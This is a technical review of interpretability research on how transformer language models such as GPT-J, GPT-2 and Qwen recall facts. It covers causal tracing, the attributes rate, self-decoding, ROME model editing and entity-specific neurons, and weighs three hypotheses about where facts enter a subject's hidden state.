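GPT-J can often name a country's currency from a hidden state taken at the country's name after only a few layers. This could mean that the state already contains the currency, which would fit the usual account of factual recall. In that account, early layers put the name together and identify the entity, MLPs write facts about it into the state at its last token, and attention later carries the requested fact to the end of the prompt. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes recall through MLPs as empirically validated. In its simplified example, one neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, another represents being in San Francisco, and a single large weight between them encodes the fact.

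The main evidence for this account comes from experiments that intervene in a model's ordinary run. Self-decoding adds less evidence than one might expect, because the second run repeats most of the steps that researchers are trying to locate.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues first restored whole hidden states in GPT-2 XL, and the effect at the last subject token peaked in layer 15 of 48. They then restored only the contributions of the MLPs or only those of attention. The noise had removed 18.6 percentage points, and the effect of restoration at that token peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

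"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that MLPs in the middle layers receive a state that identifies the subject, then output memorized properties of that subject. These outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the final token. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact.

The run with frozen MLPs supports this better than the peak does. In that run, only states from the lowest layers lost their effect. Freezing attention produced no such contrast between layers, so the answer depends on something the MLPs between the lowest and the higher layers do.

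The MLPs may not be retrieving a fact, though. In Busigin and Pinter's tests, models with GPT-2's kind of position encoding needed five to ten layers to merge a word's tokens. A state from layer 2 at the end of "Space Needle" may need the next few MLPs just to represent the tower. The frozen MLP outputs also come from a run with a garbled subject, so they could push the restored state toward something else.

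### Subject enrichment and extraction

To find out when a prompt's final token receives the information it needs, Geva and colleagues stopped it from attending to either the subject's tokens or the other words. They did this in nine neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Their prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", end just before the answer (here "Apple"). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completes correctly.

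Blocking the flow of information from the subject to the final token in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent at earlier layers. The final token therefore receives information from the relation before it receives information from the subject, even when the subject comes first in the prompt. The method can miss an early transfer, because information that moved to another position before the blocked layers can still reach the final token.

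What arrives from the subject could be the answer, a collection of facts or only an identity. To examine the subject's state, Geva and colleagues defined the *attributes rate*. For each subject, they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs about it, split them into tokens and removed common words and word fragments. The remaining tokens form a set $A_s$ of likely attributes. They then read a hidden state through the output layer, as the logit lens does, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, $T$. The rate is the percentage of these that belong to the set:

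$$\text{attributes rate} = 100 \times \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

At the last subject token, the rate rises from layer to layer and approaches 50 percent. In the middle and upper layers, it is much higher there than at the first subject token, the token after the subject, or the end of the prompt.

The name's embeddings account for little of this. Averaging them gives a rate of only 4.1 percent in GPT-2 and 11.5 percent in GPT-J. When Geva and colleagues set the early MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero, ten layers at a time, the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 fell by about 88 percent on average. Removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 percent. They call the process subject enrichment and attribute it mainly to the early MLPs, whereas Meng and colleagues emphasize the middle ones. But removing early MLPs probably also disrupts the merging of the name's tokens, so part of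 the 88 percent drop may occur because the hidden state no longer identifies the subject.

The attributes rate counts associated words, which may not be facts about the subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's state at layer 40 yields "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Buddhist", "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A state that represented only a generic Southeast Asian statesman could produce much the same list. Scoring Sukarno's state against the word set for another Indonesian president would show how much of the rate is specific to him.

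In the last stage, *extraction*, attention moves the answer to the final token. Geva and colleagues decoded each layer's attention output at that token using the model's output layer, then checked whether the top token matched the model's answer. In GPT-2, it matched in at least one layer for 68.2 percent of the prompts, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure to 30.2 percent.

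Attention seems to do more than copy the answer. When the subject's state was read in the same way, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, which is within the top 2 percent of a 50,000-token vocabulary but far from first. For 30 percent of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39 percent in GPT-J, there is an attention head whose weights link one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2, most of these heads are in layers 24 to 45. Such a head could supply the fact even if the subject's state only identified the subject.

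### Why self-decoding finds facts earlier

Facts appear much later when measured by the attributes rate than self-decoding suggests. The printed traces identify most names by about layer 3, and GPT-J's attributes are decodable from the early layers on, but the attributes rate keeps rising far beyond those layers. Geva and colleagues take their example word lists from layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 and layer 22 of 28 in GPT-J, roughly 80 percent of the way through each model.

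The difference between the two methods could produce this gap by itself. Reading a state through the output vocabulary takes almost no computation, so it finds a fact only if the state is already in the format the last layer uses for the next token. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that this reading is approximate, especially in early layers. They doubt that approximation error explains the whole rise, because the rate is low in the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

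Self-decoding runs the state through further layers, which can convert a fact into the output format or retrieve one that the state didn't contain. So the vocabulary reading tends to place a fact's arrival at too late a layer, and self-decoding at too early a layer. The fact could enter the subject's state at any layer between the two, or not at all.

### Three hypotheses

The decoding results are compatible with three hypotheses about how a model recalls, for example, the currency of Spain:

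- **Early writing:** The model adds facts about Spain to the subject's last token before the final token reads it, whatever the question is.
- **Late lookup:** The subject's last token carries only a key, meaning a vector that distinguishes Spain from other entities. Attention heads or MLPs at later tokens use the key to fetch the currency once the relation is known.
- **Redundancy:** The model does both, so one route can produce the answer when the other fails.

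They differ only when the second run can't look the fact up:

| Hypothesis | Early target layer, full second run | Second run that can read the state but not retrieve the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Early writing | success | success |
| Late lookup | success | failure |
| Redundancy | success | success for some facts |

When the target layer is early, the second run has both the relation, which the prompt supplies, and the layers that recall facts in an ordinary run. It can then produce "euro" from a hidden state that holds only a key for Spain as well as from one that already stores "euro", so success doesn't favor any of the hypotheses.

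Even if the model starts writing information into the hidden state early, we still don't know when it finishes. GPT-J's state for Spain could be only a key for looking up the currency at layer 3 but contain the currency itself by layer 12. A useful test would therefore have to remove that lookup and then compare source layers.

### Tests that could separate them

Inserting the state near the top of the model leaves few layers for a lookup. The success rate in GPT-J falls there, but placeholder contamination could be the cause. To prevent it, researchers could use Geva and colleagues' blocking technique to stop later tokens from attending to the placeholder x in every layer below the target layer. They would also need to translate early states into the format that late layers use. A trained map could do this, as long as it didn't learn the tested facts.

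One could also switch off the MLPs above the inserted state. If the fact remains decodable, those MLPs didn't supply it, though attention heads still might have, since they can also store facts. If the fact is no longer decodable, the result is harder to interpret, because a model without its upper MLPs may be unable to express anything. A detail stated in the source text, such as the color in "a purple broccoli", could serve as a control. If the damaged model still decoded "purple" but not the euro, the euro was probably missing from the state.

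Meng and colleagues' frozen-MLP run comes close to this test. Ghandeharioun and colleagues classify causal tracing as a Patchscope, so the run amounts to inserting a state at the subject's token while preventing later MLPs at that token from responding to it. Inserting states from the lowest layers fails, which is evidence that those states don't yet contain the fact in a form the model can use directly. By the higher layers, the state contains either the fact or a key for looking it up that needs no further MLPs at the subject's token. The MLPs at the final token kept working, so the experiment doesn't exclude a lookup there.

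Geva and colleagues ran an experiment similar to late insertion, but without a placeholder. They took the subject's states from layer 0, 1, 5, 10 or 20 of GPT-2 and fed them to attention in later layers, replacing the states those layers would normally read. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50 percent, a larger drop than we would expect if the later attention heads needed only a key from the first few layers.

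A mismatch between early states and late layers could also reduce extraction. But giving late layers the early states of the words that express the relation had a weaker effect, so the mismatch probably isn't the whole explanation, although those words' states may simply change less with depth. Some extraction also remained, which suggests that some answers don't depend on enrichment. Together, these results fit redundancy best, at least in GPT-2.

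The clearest test uses a decoder that lacks the fact, because it can't supply the fact from its own weights. In the PersonaQA experiments, such decoders recovered almost nothing from early hidden states, and activation oracles recovered only a small share of the facts from the middle of the model. These results count against the idea that the model writes facts into its hidden states in the first few layers. But fine-tuning on a few dozen invented people may not store facts the way pretraining does, and it is hard to remove a real fact, such as Spain's currency, from a decoder without damaging other things it has learned about Spain.

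Hochman and colleagues' experiments give a different kind of bound, on how many layers of processing the subject's token needs. If a name in Llama 3.1 8B has to pass through only about the first five layers before the model can answer a question about it, most such questions don't require later enrichment at that token. The early layers might already have written the fact there, or they might have written a key that the model uses to look up the fact at later tokens.

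### Tracing a fact and editing it

If causal tracing locates a fact, changing the weights at that location should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues used this idea in ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that alters one weight matrix in one MLP. They treat the matrix as a memory that returns a value vector for a key vector. The key $k_*$ comes from the subject's last token, and they search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model output a new object, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. They then change the matrix so that

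$$\hat W k_* = v_*$$

with as little effect as possible on its other contents. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that these MLPs store facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to individual facts succeed more at layers where the tracing effect is larger. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where such edits are usually made, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but the edits still succeeded. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13).

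Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Using both raised the total only to 94.8 percent. These figures are less striking than they look because ROME's average score is above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from that one layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain.

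The broader result from Hase and colleagues is more persuasive. They used four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most on a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to produce the right answer despite noise on the subject.

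Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, an edit to one layer might override what several others contribute. They still think tracing helps show where the model carries factual information in an ordinary run, which is a different question from where an intervention can change it. Self-decoding is also an intervention, so it shows where researchers can obtain a fact, and only indirectly where the model normally gets it.

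Models may also recall facts at tokens outside the subject, as the noise experiments on GPT-J's multi-hop answers suggested. *Layer-Order Inversion* cites earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after losing the knowledge needed for the first hop, as one would expect if they could reach the answer in more than one way.

### Differences between model families

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 and GPT-J, which may not be typical. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model completed correctly. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also had a large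 effect.

The next experiment seemed to contradict this. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's state but kept one component at its value from the noisy run, choosing the layer with the most concentrated effect. The table shows how much of the recovery was lost:

| Model | Attention kept noisy | MLP kept noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
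| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, MLPs matter far more than attention in every model, including the two based on Qwen. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention because information can take other routes when one layer is disabled. They set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and used a version of the attributes rate that also accepts words with similar meanings. Removing early attention substantially lowered this rate in the Qwen-based models. They conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

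The results show that early attention is necessary, but not that it stores facts. Attention also carries information from the earlier tokens of a name to the last one. Restoring attention's output in a run where the subject has been corrupted with noise restores that information, and removing it from an ordinary run leaves the last token without the rest of its name. Either intervention could therefore change the answer even if the MLPs contained every fact. The split between model families isn't clean either, since LLaMA 3.2 3B depends on early attention in the last test and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gives inconsistent results.

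### Neurons for individual entities

Some of the clearest evidence for a key comes from a Qwen model. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single MLP neurons that respond to one entity, which they call entity cells. They ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. After standardizing each activation to a value $z$ relative to unrelated prompts, they ranked the neurons by

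$$S = \frac{(\mathrm{mean}\ z)^2}{\mathrm{std}\ z + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron scores high if it responds strongly to the entity and by about the same amount whatever the prompt asks.

The top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers for 99 percent of 200 popular entities. To test whether the model uses these neurons, Yona and colleagues reversed the sign of their activations and amplified them. At a factor of −3, the score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Such interventions had a selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities.

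They also tried to restore an entity that the prompt doesn't name. In questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they set the state at X to an average over many entities and then activated the cell for one of them. A correct answer appeared among the top five next tokens for 63.3 percent of the 109 questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt includes the name. With the average alone, or with another entity's cell, the figure was 1.8 percent. The 63.3 percent is somewhat optimistic, because they chose the activation strength separately for each entity from nine values up to 200.

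The X procedure is close to self-decoding, with one neuron's output in place of a whole hidden state. The intervention happens in the first few layers, so the later layers can still supply the spouse's name. This fits the idea that an early state needs to contain little more than a key. It doesn't rule out enrichment, because the next MLPs might respond to the key by writing facts at X before the final token reads them.

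The cell's role is also compatible with the importance of early attention in Qwen models. Attention could bring the parts of a name together, and an MLP neuron could then respond to the combination, as the experiments on split words suggest.

Yona and colleagues argue that the cells represent an entity's identity, not its spelling. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" lead to the same cell, as do variants of "Paris" in several languages. But in their full list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. These pairs share a last word but refer to different things, so at least some cells may respond mainly to the end of a name. They also found early candidate cells in the other six models they tested, but the evidence that those models use them is weaker.
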